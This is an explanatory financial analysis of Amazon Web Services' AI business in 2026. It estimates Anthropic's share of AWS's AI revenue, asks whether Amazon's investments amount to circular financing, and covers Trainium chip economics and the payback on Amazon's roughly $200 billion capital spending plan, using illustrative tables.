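Sean averages the $110 billion minimum over the contract's ten years, which gives $11 billion a year. That is 73% of the $15 billion run rate, or 44% of July's $25 billion. This average is a poor guide to spending in early 2026 because the contract had not started and payments will probably rise as AWS opens more data centers.

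Anthropic's total spending on computing gives a better estimate. Sean reports that it spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up about 77% from the second. Second-quarter spending was therefore about $5.6 billion. There are two simple ways to work back from there to the first quarter:

- Anthropic spent about 48 cents on computing per dollar of revenue in the second quarter. At the same rate, its first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion implies spending of about $2.3 billion.
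- If spending also grew 77% between the first and second quarters, it started from about $3.1 billion.

The higher figure seems more likely, because a developer has to pay for training its next model even when sales are still small.

Anthropic has not published AWS's share of this spending. It calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider", which suggests a large share, but it also rents computing capacity from Google. The table shows what percentage of AWS's $3.75 billion in AI revenue Anthropic would have supplied under different assumptions. It leaves out AWS's fees on Bedrock sales.

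| Anthropic's computing spending in the quarter | If AWS received 40% | If AWS received 60% | If AWS received 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.3 billion | 25% | 37% | 49% |
| $3.1 billion | 33% | 50% | 66% |

Some of Anthropic's payments to AWS were for ordinary computing, which Amazon probably doesn't count as AI, so these percentages may be slightly too high.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) implies much higher spending. It reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Subtracting $5.6 billion for the second quarter from the $12.1 billion total leaves $6.5 billion for the first. Anthropic's spending would then have fallen in the second quarter, while its revenue more than doubled. If AWS had received 60% of the $6.5 billion, Anthropic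 alone would have paid it about $3.9 billion, slightly more than the $3.75 billion a quarter implied by the $15 billion run rate. The $9.7 billion may include research costs other than computing.

The number of chips provides a separate check. A million Trainium2 chips running throughout the quarter's 90 days would total 2.16 billion chip-hours. At 50 cents an hour, Anthropic would have paid AWS $1.08 billion, or 29% of AWS's AI revenue for the quarter. At $1 an hour, it would have paid $2.16 billion, or 58%. These prices are illustrative, since the companies have not published theirs, and Anthropic may have had fewer chips in January than in April. But both results fall within the range in the table.

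Anthropic probably also explains much of the run rate's rise from $15 billion to $25 billion. On these estimates, its computing spending rose by between $2.5 billion and $3.3 billion from the first quarter to the second, while AWS's quarterly AI revenue rose by about $2.5 billion. If AWS received half of Anthropic's extra spending, Anthropic accounted for between half and two-thirds of AWS's AI growth. AWS may have received less than half, because Anthropic also began renting from SpaceX in May.

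### Is Amazon paying for its own revenue?

In *circular financing*, a company invests in a customer that then spends the money on the company's products. The company's cash comes back as revenue, which can make demand look stronger than it is.

Suppose Amazon buys $100 of shares in an AI developer that has no other money. The developer spends all $100 on AWS, and AWS spends $65 to provide the computing. AWS makes a profit of $35, and this 35% margin matches its overall margin in 2025.

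| Step | Amazon's cash | AWS's revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys the shares | –$100 | – | – |
| The developer pays AWS | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| AWS pays its costs | –$65 | – | –$65 |
| **Total** | **–$65** | **+$100** | **+$35** |

Amazon reports $100 of revenue and $35 of profit but has $65 less cash than before. Its free cash flow also rises by $35, because buying shares in another company counts as neither an operating cost nor capital spending.

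Amazon still owns the shares, which could be worth far more than $65 if the developer succeeds. If it fails, Amazon will have given away $65 of computing, but the $100 will remain in its past revenue. If the developer had paid with money from its own customers, Amazon would have gained $35 in cash without investing anything.

### How much of the revenue could be circular?

By the end of March 2026, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic over more than two years. Even if Anthropic had spent all of it on AWS, that would be about half one year's AI revenue at the April run rate. Amazon announced its OpenAI investment on February 27, so that money could have paid for only the last month or so of OpenAI's first-quarter computing.

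Anthropic also has its own sales, but in 2025 it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of almost $4.6 billion. Investors' money therefore covered nearly two-thirds of its costs, so the charge of circular financing has some merit for that year.

It is much weaker for 2026. Anthropic's first-quarter sales of $4.8 billion were well above either estimate of its computing spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Since Anthropic still has most of its investors' money, it is paying its bills mainly with customers' money. OpenAI also has large sales, and Jassy put its run rate near $30 billion in his letter.

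Most of Anthropic's funding came from other investors. Amazon's $18 billion is about 13% of the total Mowshowitz gives. Amazon's share of OpenAI's latest round is much larger, at $50 billion of a $110 billion round that also included SoftBank and Nvidia, according to GeekWire. Nvidia has a commercial interest in OpenAI because it makes many of the chips OpenAI uses.

Both developers' cloud commitments are also far larger than Amazon's investments in them. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion, while Amazon has agreed to invest at most $33 billion in it. OpenAI's two commitments total $138 billion, against $50 billion from Amazon. At least $77 billion of Anthropic's payments and $88 billion of OpenAI's must therefore come from other sources. This is good evidence against the claim that Amazon is funding all of its own sales, but it doesn't show whether the developers can raise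 the rest.

Amazon's large investments in Anthropic and OpenAI weaken Jassy's claim that companies are choosing AWS for AI, because both companies agreed to large AWS contracts alongside those investments. Their spending is real revenue, but it is weaker evidence than an ordinary customer's spending that AWS wins business on its prices and services.

Amazon's influence over Anthropic has limits, though. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by strategic business partners. Amazon's investment also has not stopped Anthropic from committing to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, both competitors of Amazon.

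### Do gains on the Anthropic stake count as AWS revenue?

AWS's revenue and operating profit do not include Amazon's gains on its Anthropic investments. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of these pre-tax gains as non-operating income in the first quarter of 2026. Of this, $12.3 billion came from raising the value of shares it already held and $4.5 billion from converting loans, called convertible notes, into shares, according to *Amazon's Anthropic Stake Skyrockets As the AI Startup Heads for an IPO* (2026).

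The gains were larger than AWS's operating profit of $14.2 billion that quarter. They help explain why Amazon's net income rose to $30.3 billion, from $17.1 billion a year earlier. A shareholder who looked only at net income could easily have overestimated how much Amazon was earning from selling AI.

The effect reversed in the third quarter. Amazon reported that operating profit rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion but net income fell slightly, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

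Fortune reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April, based on a $380 billion valuation of the company. That valuation later reached $965 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing, apparently Amazon's, that records a further $50.5 billion of gains on Anthropic shares in the second quarter. The amount is plausible for Amazon because its $32 billion of preferred shares would have gained about $49 billion if they had risen in line with Anthropic's valuation.

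The value of convertible notes depends partly on judgment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion, which is more than the April AI run rate.

### What if one of these customers can't pay?

Anthropic's contract protects Amazon against a modest fall in demand, because Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. That protection depends on Anthropic being able to pay, and its minimum alone is about 19% of AWS's backlog.

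Anthropic looks able to pay in the short term. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations to all suppliers is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

These obligations look harder for Anthropic to meet in later years. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of them before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Its revenue will have to grow substantially to cover that along with salaries and other costs.

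Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments to it. Kahn notes that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and puts Anthropic's remaining contracted revenue at about $10.8 billion as of June. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 龙. AWS therefore depends partly on customers that may have no contract with it.

Anthropic's profits are also thin compared with its spending. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third after spending about $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss shows how quickly computing costs can erase a profit, but it isn't a sign that Anthropic is running out of money, because the company chose to buy the extra capacity.

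AWS could also lose business without Anthropic getting into trouble, because Anthropic could meet its minimum and send any additional work elsewhere. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), although either company can end that deal with 90 days' notice.

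If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a major customer and much of the value of its investment at the same time. OpenAI might pick up some of Anthropic's customers, which would reduce AWS's losses. That would help less if Anthropic failed because of a general fall in AI prices or in investors' willingness to fund AI, since OpenAI would suffer too.

The damage to AWS would also depend on whether other customers wanted the computing capacity Anthropic gave up. AWS was turning customers away in 2026, so it could probably have rented much of that capacity to others. Trainium machines might take longer to rent out than Nvidia machines, because customers may have to adapt their software to Amazon's chips. But Amazon reports that more than 100,000 customers already use Trainium. It also reports that Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium, so AWS could use some of the freed chips for Bedrock.

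## How could Amazon's chips business be larger than its AI business?

In his April letter, Jassy put the run rate of Amazon's chips business above $20 billion, compared with $15 billion for AWS's AI revenue. The chips figure can be larger because it covers more than AI chips. Besides Trainium, it includes Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors and its Nitro chips, which handle networking inside EC2 machines.

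The AI figure also includes revenue that has little to do with Amazon's chips, such as rent from machines with Nvidia processors. So the two figures overlap, but each includes revenue that the other doesn't.

### How do the two figures overlap?

The table shows which AWS revenue counts toward each figure. The dollar amounts are invented, but they add up to the published totals of $20 billion and $15 billion.

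| Only in the chips figure | In both figures | Only in the AI figure |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton machines running ordinary software, and Nitro's share of ordinary EC2 rentals | Trainium machines that customers rent to train or run AI models | Machines with Nvidia chips, and AI software that doesn't run on Amazon's chips |
| $12 billion | $8 billion | $7 billion |

The combined revenue in this example is $27 billion, not $35 billion, because Trainium's $8 billion is included in both the $20 billion and the $15 billion.

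Amazon doesn't publish the overlap, but the number of chips allows a rough estimate. Amazon (2026) reported in February that it had taken delivery of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. If each rented for 50 cents to $1 an hour, they would bring in $6 billion to $12 billion a year, so Graviton and Nitro probably supplied a large part of the $20 billion. That is believable for Graviton, which 98% of EC2's 1,000 largest customers use, according to the letter.

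### What does Amazon credit to a chip?

Amazon says it earns its chips revenue only through EC2. It has not explained how it divides the price of an EC2 rental between the chips and everything else the customer gets, including memory, electricity and data center space.

Suppose a customer pays $100 to rent a Graviton machine. Amazon could count the whole $100 as chips revenue, or only the part it attributes to the processor. Nearly all current EC2 machines also contain Nitro chips, including those with Nvidia chips, so counting the full rent of every such machine would probably put the total far above $20 billion. Amazon presumably counts only a share of that rent, and a small change in the share could move the total by billions of dollars.

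It is also unclear how Amazon counts Bedrock, which runs mostly on Trainium but whose customers don't rent EC2 machines. Amazon might treat Bedrock as if it were an EC2 customer and credit some of its revenue to Trainium, or it might leave that revenue out of the chips figure. Leaving it out would make the overlap between the two run rates smaller.

### How fast is the chips business growing?

Amazon's chips figure appeared to double in the two months to April partly because Amazon added Nitro to it. The run rate of over $10 billion that Amazon reported on February 5 covered only Trainium and Graviton.

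Jassy said on the April 29 earnings call that the chips business grew by nearly 40% from the previous quarter, according to MarketBeat's transcript. If he used the wider definition for both quarters, a $20 billion run rate implies about $14.3 billion at the end of 2025. Real growth would then explain about $5.7 billion of the $10 billion rise. The other $4.3 billion would come from adding Nitro, or from a February figure that was already well above $10 billion.

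| Announced in 2026 | Chips included | Chips run rate | AI run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trainium and Graviton | Over $10 billion | Not published |
| April | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro | Over $20 billion | Over $15 billion |
| July | Presumably the same three | Over $25 billion | Over $25 billion |

By July the chips business was no longer clearly the larger of the two. Its published run rate had risen 25% in a quarter, while AI's had risen 67%. Limited supply may be one reason. Trainium2 was largely sold out by April, so AWS had to install new chips to earn much more from Trainium, but it could also add AI revenue from Nvidia machines and other developers' models. Graviton's ordinary business may also have grown more slowly than AI, but Amazon hasn't published growth rates for each chip.

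Jassy gave no new chips run rate in his prepared remarks in October, but he said chips revenue was growing by triple-digit percentages a year. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) still used July's figure after the results. According to 鲍's account of the call, revenue commitments for Graviton and Trainium had each grown more than 20-fold in a year.

### Where does the $50 billion come from?

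Jassy also wrote that the chips run rate would be about $50 billion if the business stood alone and sold the chips it made in 2026 to AWS and other buyers. That figure is higher than the actual run rate mostly because a company records the full price of a chip when it sells it, but records rental revenue over several years.

A hypothetical company can sell each chip for $10,000 or rent it out for $3,000 a year for five years. The rent totals more than the sale price because it also has to cover electricity, the building and the delay in getting paid. The company doubles its production twice and then holds it steady.

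| Year | Chips made | Revenue from selling them | Chips in service if rented | Revenue from renting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1.0 million | 100 | $0.3 million |
| 2 | 200 | $2.0 million | 300 | $0.9 million |
| 3 | 400 | $4.0 million | 700 | $2.1 million |
| 4 | 400 | $4.0 million | 1,100 | $3.3 million |
| 5 | 400 | $4.0 million | 1,500 | $4.5 million |

In the third year, renting brings in about half as much as selling would, so an outsider could easily underestimate how many chips the company makes. By the fifth year, renting brings in more. Amazon's $20 billion was 40% of its hypothetical $50 billion, as one would expect from a business that is increasing production quickly.

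Jassy therefore has a point when he says the run rate understates the business. But Amazon is not missing out on $50 billion in revenue, because AWS would be the main buyer and Amazon's total sales exclude what it sells to itself. Amazon would also lose the rental income from any chip it sold to someone else.

The $50 billion depends on prices that Amazon has not published. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, of $20,000 to $25,000 per Trainium3 chip. In October, AWS was installing about 2.25 million AI chips a year, based on Jassy's figure of one every 14 seconds. If two-thirds of those were Trainium3, the Trainium3 chips would be worth $30 billion to $38 billion at the estimated prices. So $50 billion is plausible, though Graviton and Nitro, which are not AI chips, would seem to have to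 supply the other $12 billion to $20 billion.

Some later claims build on this hypothetical $50 billion. On the April call, Jassy said that Amazon's chips business was, as best the company could tell, among the world's three largest for data centers. That ranking makes sense only if one compares the $50 billion with other chipmakers' sales. TechSpot writes that revenue could reach $100 billion by the time Amazon ships chips to outside customers, but this doubles the hypothetical figure. Doubling Amazon's reported chip revenue would give a little over $50 billion.

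### Is Trainium cheaper for customers?

Amazon says Trainium2 had about 30% better *price-performance*, or work per dollar, than comparable GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells. At that rate, $100 spent on Trainium2 buys as much work as $130 spent on GPUs, so the same job costs about 23% less.

Amazon says Trainium3 offers 30% to 40% better price-performance than Trainium2, which was itself 30% ahead of the GPUs it competed against. Together, these gains would give customers 1.69 to 1.82 times as much work per dollar as those GPUs, cutting the cost of a job by 41% to 45%. But Nvidia has since released better GPUs, and Amazon's letter doesn't name the GPUs or tasks it compared. AWS also sets its own rental prices, so it could improve Trainium's price-performance just by charging less.

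According to 鲍, customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by using Amazon's chips. At a run rate of $25 billion, they would have paid about $6.3 billion for those chips in the quarter, so the same work would have cost about $8.3 billion without them. That is a saving of 24%, close to the 23% implied by Amazon's claim about Trainium2. Amazon's numbers are therefore consistent, but that may be because it calculated the savings from its own price-performance estimates.

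The best outside evidence came in late November. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, published results for Trainium3 on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays real sessions of AI agents writing software. Trainium3 did more work per dollar of cost than every other chip in the comparison except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives the figures against Nvidia's GB300, the generation before Vera Rubin:

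| | Trainium3 | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost per chip-hour | $1.05 | $2.31 |
| Work per dollar, at Trainium3's best | 2.28 | 1 |
| Wait for the first token, for 90% of requests | Up to 4.5 seconds | Up to 1.8 seconds |

Nearly all of Trainium3's advantage here comes from its lower cost. It performed only 4% better than the GB300, which costs 2.2 times as much per hour. These figures are SemiAnalysis's estimates of the cost of owning and running the chips, not the prices AWS charges. AWS decides how much of the saving to pass on, so the result is better evidence of savings for Amazon than for its customers.

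The test was not fully independent either. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* that Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results and that they are a preview. Chen and colleagues also thank Amazon's engineers for helping to validate a separate set of low-level tests of the chip. The benchmark used a single open-weight model, and its typical request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. A chatbot that answers short questions could get quite different results, and its users would notice the slower first token more.

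### How hard is it to switch to Trainium?

Price-performance leaves out the work of moving software from one chip to another. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips, using its CUDA software platform. Spending three months of an engineer's time adapting a program to save $10,000 on computing probably loses money, but a developer that spends billions on computing can afford a whole team to do it.

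Switching used to be especially hard for training. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, explain that researchers had to relearn how to write basic training code because Trainium didn't properly support PyTorch, the most common framework for building AI models. Amazon has since built software that does. SemiAnalysis's engineers tried it for a couple of weeks and liked it, but they found some bugs and judged it "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity.

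Amazon says that companies including Anthropic, Ricoh and Splash Music cut their training costs by up to 50% compared with alternatives. A 50% cut would mean twice the work per dollar, far more than the 30% improvement Amazon claims for Trainium2, so the figure probably describes the best cases.

Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, seems more typical of smaller customers. TechSpot reports that its engineers began adapting a model to Trainium in March and had it running within a couple of months, with help from Amazon employees and AI agents. A co-founder was surprised by how quickly Trainium was improving. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia's chips.

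AI agents could make it easier for everyone to switch chips, since they are increasingly good at rewriting software for a new chip. Amazon is also paying $7.5 billion for most of the technology and team of Decart AI, whose tools help programs run on different chips. But if switching becomes easy, customers will also find it easier to leave Trainium.

### How much could the chips save Amazon?

Jassy expects Trainium to save Amazon "tens of billions" of dollars of capital spending a year once it reaches scale. The SemiAnalysis estimates make this believable. TechSpot puts a comparable Nvidia chip, the GB200, at about $53,000, which is $28,000 to $33,000 more than a Trainium3. Amazon would save $20 billion a year if it bought roughly 600,000 to 700,000 Trainium3 chips a year instead of GB200s. In October it was installing AI chips at about three times that rate, and Jassy said in April that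 Trainium made up the largest share of them.

This calculation assumes that one Trainium3 does the work of one Nvidia chip. The AgentX result supports that for one kind of inference, but other work could need more Trainium chips. The calculation also leaves out what Amazon spends on designing the chips and writing software for them, and any discount that Nvidia would give such a large buyer.

The letter also claims that Trainium will give Amazon an operating margin advantage of "several hundred basis points" over using other companies' chips for inference. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points, so 300 of them would add $3 of operating profit for every $100 of revenue.

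The two claims are roughly consistent. If Amazon saved $20 billion on chips every year and the chips lasted five years, its yearly depreciation would eventually be $20 billion lower. That would add 400 basis points to the margin of a business with $500 billion in revenue, as long as Amazon kept the savings rather than cutting prices. AWS was less than a third of that size in April, so Jassy was describing a much larger business.

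AWS's margin has since risen, reaching 39% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Statementdog's transcript. That was 520 basis points higher than a year earlier after removing an accounting gain. Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, credited better use of capacity and tight control of fixed costs, and mentioned Amazon's cheaper in-house chips. He didn't say how much each contributed, so the rise is consistent with Jassy's claim but doesn't confirm it.

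### What will change when Amazon sells Trainium?

Amazon became more definite about selling its chips during 2026. In April Jassy wrote that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of them one day. In June Peter DeSantis, who runs the chips business, said Amazon was in talks with potential buyers, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026), a Russian report based on Bloomberg's. He pointed to growing demand outside the United States for computing under local control. On October 29 Jassy said Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS late in 2027.

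Amazon has not yet disclosed many of the terms of its chip sales. *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) suggests that the missing details may matter more than the announcement. TechSpot reports that Amazon will begin by selling complete systems, and that its engineers are testing Trainium in data centers AWS didn't build and with different networking equipment. Sales of Graviton could follow.

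*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) argues that Amazon has a strong case for selling its chips to outside customers, because competitors charge such large markups that Amazon could undercut them and still make a good profit. Amazon would also get its money sooner, and the buyer would pay for the building and the electricity. There is a precedent, since Google already sells its own AI chips to outside customers.

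The main argument against selling chips is that Amazon doesn't have enough of them. DeSantis told Bloomberg that the biggest challenge would be getting enough supply from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. While supply is short, every chip Amazon sells is one that AWS can't rent out. A customer that runs Trainium in its own building also has less reason to buy storage and databases from AWS. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked in July how the return on selling chips would compare with the return on renting them. Jassy talked about strong demand but didn't compare the two.

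Outside sales would also make the chips run rate harder to interpret, because rent tends to continue from one quarter to the next while a sale happens once. If Amazon sold $2 billion of Trainium systems in one quarter, multiplying that quarter's revenue by four would add $8 billion to the run rate, even if Amazon sold none the next quarter.

It is also unclear whether these sales would count as AWS's AI revenue. In December 2025, Amazon moved its chip designers out of AWS and into an organization under DeSantis that reports directly to Jassy. Xie and colleagues say it has its own profit and loss account. If Amazon records outside sales there, its AI business could grow without changing the AWS figure.

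## How does Amazon expect $200 billion of capital spending to pay off?

Amazon expects the data centers and servers it buys in 2026 to bring in more cash over their working lives than they cost, with much of it arriving from 2027 onward. It has not published its forecast, but Jassy has described enough of the reasoning to test it with a simple example. The result depends mostly on how long AI chips stay useful and how much of their capacity customers pay for.

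### What did the February plan cover?

On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that it would spend about $200 billion that year, 56% more than the $128 billion it spent in 2025 (ABC News, *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates*, 2026).

Amazon's shares fell as much as 10% that evening, and the plan might strain its finances. Free cash flow for 2025 was $11.2 billion, according to AllMind's *Q4 2025 Amazon.com Inc Earnings Call*. Adding that to the year's capital spending gives about $139 billion of cash from operations. If capital spending rose by $72 billion to $200 billion in 2026, free cash flow would turn negative unless cash from operations grew by at least $61 billion, or 44%, in one year.

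The budget covers more than AI. Amazon's February announcement also mentioned chips, robotics and satellites. In July, Jassy said most of the money would support "AI and AWS", which includes the ordinary servers and storage behind AWS's core business. Amazon has not published how much will go to AI and how much to the core business, and the two share many buildings.

Some of the rest goes to warehouses. Amazon expected to more than double its robotic arms in 2026 and was fitting older warehouses with its newest equipment, according to Statementdog's transcript. Another part goes to Amazon Leo, a satellite internet network with nearly 400 satellites in orbit by July. Jassy planned more than 20 launches in 2026 and more than 30 in 2027.

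A change in how Amazon accounts for the satellites could also raise its reported capital spending. The company had been charging much of their cost directly against profit. Its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said in April that it expected to start recording some production and launch costs as long-lived assets in the fourth quarter, according to MarketBeat's transcript.

### Why is it misleading to divide $200 billion by $15 billion?

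Amazon's $200 billion spending plan is about 13 times its $15 billion AI run rate, which is the inverse of Thurrott's 7.5 cents on the dollar. Both ratios are flawed measures of the return on AI spending, because the budget also covers robots, satellites and equipment that AWS will rent out later. According to the letter, much of what AWS buys in 2026 will start earning money in 2027 and 2028.

The division also compares one year's revenue with the full price of assets that last much longer. All these problems make the spending look worse than it is.

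Revenue overstates the return on this spending, because AWS has to pay for electricity, staff and repairs before it can recover any of its investment. A business that took in $200 billion from $200 billion of equipment would still lose money.

A fair comparison would set the cost of the AI equipment Amazon bought in one year against the revenue that equipment earns over its life, minus running costs. Amazon doesn't publish any of those numbers for AI.

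Amazon's cash flow figures imply capital spending of $115.9 billion in the year to September 2025. Over the next twelve months, AWS's total run rate rose by $52 billion, from $132 billion to $184 billion. As a rough comparison, AWS added 45 cents of yearly sales for each dollar Amazon had spent the year before.

The return on AWS's own spending was probably higher, because some of the $115.9 billion went to Amazon's stores or replaced worn-out equipment. But part of the sales growth could have come from higher prices or fuller use of older machines. The 45 cents is revenue rather than profit, and it includes core services as well as AI.

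### How does the cash cycle work?

According to the letter, AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers. Jassy said on the July earnings call that this range covers two different cycles.

Spending on a data center starts about two years before AWS can put servers in it, but the building lasts 30 years or more. AWS buys servers and networking equipment only a few months before using them, and they last at least five to six years. Jassy said that this equipment takes "a little less than three years" on average to break even, but he did not say which costs he was counting.

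Suppose AWS spends $100 on a new project:

- The building costs $30, which AWS pays in equal parts over two years.
- The servers cost $70, and AWS buys them at the end of the second year.
- From the third year, customers rent all the capacity for $40 a year.
- Electricity, staff and repairs cost $15 a year.
- The servers last five years and the building lasts 30.

These amounts are invented and leave out tax and interest. They fit Jassy's claim, because the servers bring in $25 a year after running costs and so recover their $70 cost in 2.8 years. The $40 of yearly revenue is also close to the 45 cents per dollar calculated above.

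| Year | Capital spending | Revenue minus running costs | Total cash so far | Depreciation | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | – | –$15 | – | – |
| 2 | $85 | – | –$100 | – | – |
| 3 | – | $25 | –$75 | $15 | $10 |
| 4 | – | $25 | –$50 | $15 | $10 |
| 5 | – | $25 | –$25 | $15 | $10 |
| 6 | – | $25 | $0 | $15 | $10 |
| 7 | – | $25 | +$25 | $15 | $10 |

The servers depreciate by $14 a year and the building by $1. AWS therefore reports a profit on the project in its first year, with an operating margin of 25%, even though it ends that year with $75 of its spending still to recover.

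The project breaks even at the end of year 6, after four years of billing. That is later than the "less than three years" Jassy gave because this calculation includes the cost of the building and counts from Amazon's first payment.

When the servers reach the end of their useful life in year 7, AWS has $25 more than it spent and a building with 25 years of use left. If the building were worthless in year 7, the project would have returned about 7.5% a year, which is modest for a risky investment.

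The next set of servers would do better. AWS would spend another $70, collect $125 over five years, and come out $55 ahead. Jassy expects each data center to house at least five or six generations of servers. If every generation in the example earned as much as the first, the return over 30 years would be about 14% a year. So much of the payoff depends on servers Amazon hasn't bought yet and customers it may not have found.

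### What if the chips become outdated or stand idle?

A chip can become unprofitable to run long before it breaks. If a new chip does the same work with half the electricity, customers may not pay enough for the old one to cover its running costs.

The next table shows how much cash the project has gained or lost by the time its first servers retire. It assumes running costs stay at $15 a year even when AWS can't rent out everything.

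| Servers stay useful for | Customers pay for all capacity | Customers pay for 80% | Customers pay for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | –$25 | –$49 | –$73 |
| 4 years | $0 | –$32 | –$64 |
| 5 years | +$25 | –$15 | –$55 |
| 6 years | +$50 | +$2 | –$46 |

If customers pay for only 80% of the capacity, the project needs six years to recover its cash instead of four. A 20% price cut would have the same effect. The actual losses from idle machines would be somewhat smaller, because they use less electricity. AWS would still own the building in every case.

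Long contracts offer some protection. Jassy said in July that most new AI capacity was going to customers on terms of at least five years. In the example, a five-year contract for all the capacity would secure the $25 surplus as long as the customer could keep paying. If better chips came out in the second year, the customer would still have to pay for the older ones.

But long contracts expose AWS to rising costs. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked Jassy in July how AWS's prices allowed for more expensive components. Jassy replied that signed contracts keep their agreed prices and that AWS factors current costs into new ones. In the example, if AWS had already agreed its price and the servers then cost $80 instead of $70, they would take 3.2 years to break even, and the surplus at the end of year 7 would fall from $25 to $15.

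### Why does growth hurt free cash flow?

Jassy argues in his letter that free cash flow suffers when capital spending grows much faster than revenue, and recovers once spending growth slows. To see how, suppose Amazon starts a project like the one in the earlier example every year. In one case each project costs $100, and in the other each is 50% bigger than the one before. By year 7, five projects are earning money in both cases.

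| Year 7 | Projects stay the same size | Each project is 50% bigger |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue minus running costs | $125 | $330 |
| Capital spending | $100 | $816 |
| Free cash flow | +$25 | –$487 |
| Operating profit | $50 | $132 |

The faster-growing company makes more than twice as much profit as the other but has a huge cash shortfall, even though each of its projects is just as good.

Negative free cash flow does not show that Amazon's investments are good, because a company building data centers that nobody wanted would also run short of cash. The best test would be to compare the cash AWS's older AI data centers earn each year with what they cost, but Amazon doesn't publish results by year of construction.

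AWS's history gives Jassy's argument some support. He wrote that AWS went through the same cycle in its first period of rapid growth and that Amazon "liked the results". But demand grew more gradually then, so Amazon had more time to see whether one set of data centers paid off before starting the next.

### How much do customer commitments guarantee?

The letter mainly cites customers' commitments as evidence that the spending isn't guesswork, but Jassy has not said what percentage of AWS's 2026 spending they cover. By July he was saying that customers had reserved most of the capacity AWS would add in 2027 and quite a bit of the capacity for 2028.

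AWS's backlog gives a figure for the contracts, though not for how much of the year's spending they cover.

| End of quarter | Backlog | What is known about its contents |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $200 billion | Excludes deals reached in October 2025 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $364 billion | Excludes Anthropic's contract, announced in April |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $496 billion | Probably includes Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion |
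| Third quarter of 2026 | $578 billion | Amazon also announced new agreements with OpenAI, Meta and others |

Anthropic's contract could account for 83% of the $132 billion increase in AWS's backlog in the second quarter. The third quarter's $82 billion increase had no single explanation of that size. Because delivering services reduces the backlog, that quarter's new contracts must have been worth more than $82 billion, and could have been worth as much as $128 billion if all of the quarter's $46 billion in sales came out of the backlog.

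Jassy said in April that the backlog had "reasonable breadth" and did not come from just one or two customers. Still, Anthropic's minimum commitment and OpenAI's first two commitments add up to $248 billion, or 43% of the third-quarter total. Their actual share would be lower if the two companies had already used part of those commitments, or higher if OpenAI's latest agreement was large.

The backlog leaves out pay-as-you-go customers and any contracts that existing customers may sign later, so AWS's future sales could be much higher than the backlog suggests.

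A contract doesn't guarantee AWS a profit, because AWS still has to build and run what it has sold. In the example, $100 of capital spending produces $200 of revenue over five years. At that ratio, delivering $578 billion of services would take about $289 billion of capital spending, although Amazon has already spent some of that.

The revenue is also spread over many years. If AWS earned the whole backlog evenly over eight years, the term of OpenAI's expansion, it would bring in about $72 billion a year, or 39% of its third-quarter run rate.

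Most importantly, a contract is much shorter than a data center's life. After a ten-year commitment ends, AWS has to find customers for the remaining 20 years.

### What has happened since April?

On July 30, Jassy raised the spending plan to $220 billion and blamed higher memory prices. S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts had already expected an increase, to $206.1 billion on average. It attributed the rise mainly to continued investment in AI infrastructure, but Jassy's explanation implies that Amazon was paying more for much the same equipment.

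Amazon kept its target of doubling power capacity by the end of 2027. Gawrelski pointed out that AWS's backlog was already 2.5 times what it had been when Amazon set that target. Jassy said the spending forecast took the backlog into account.

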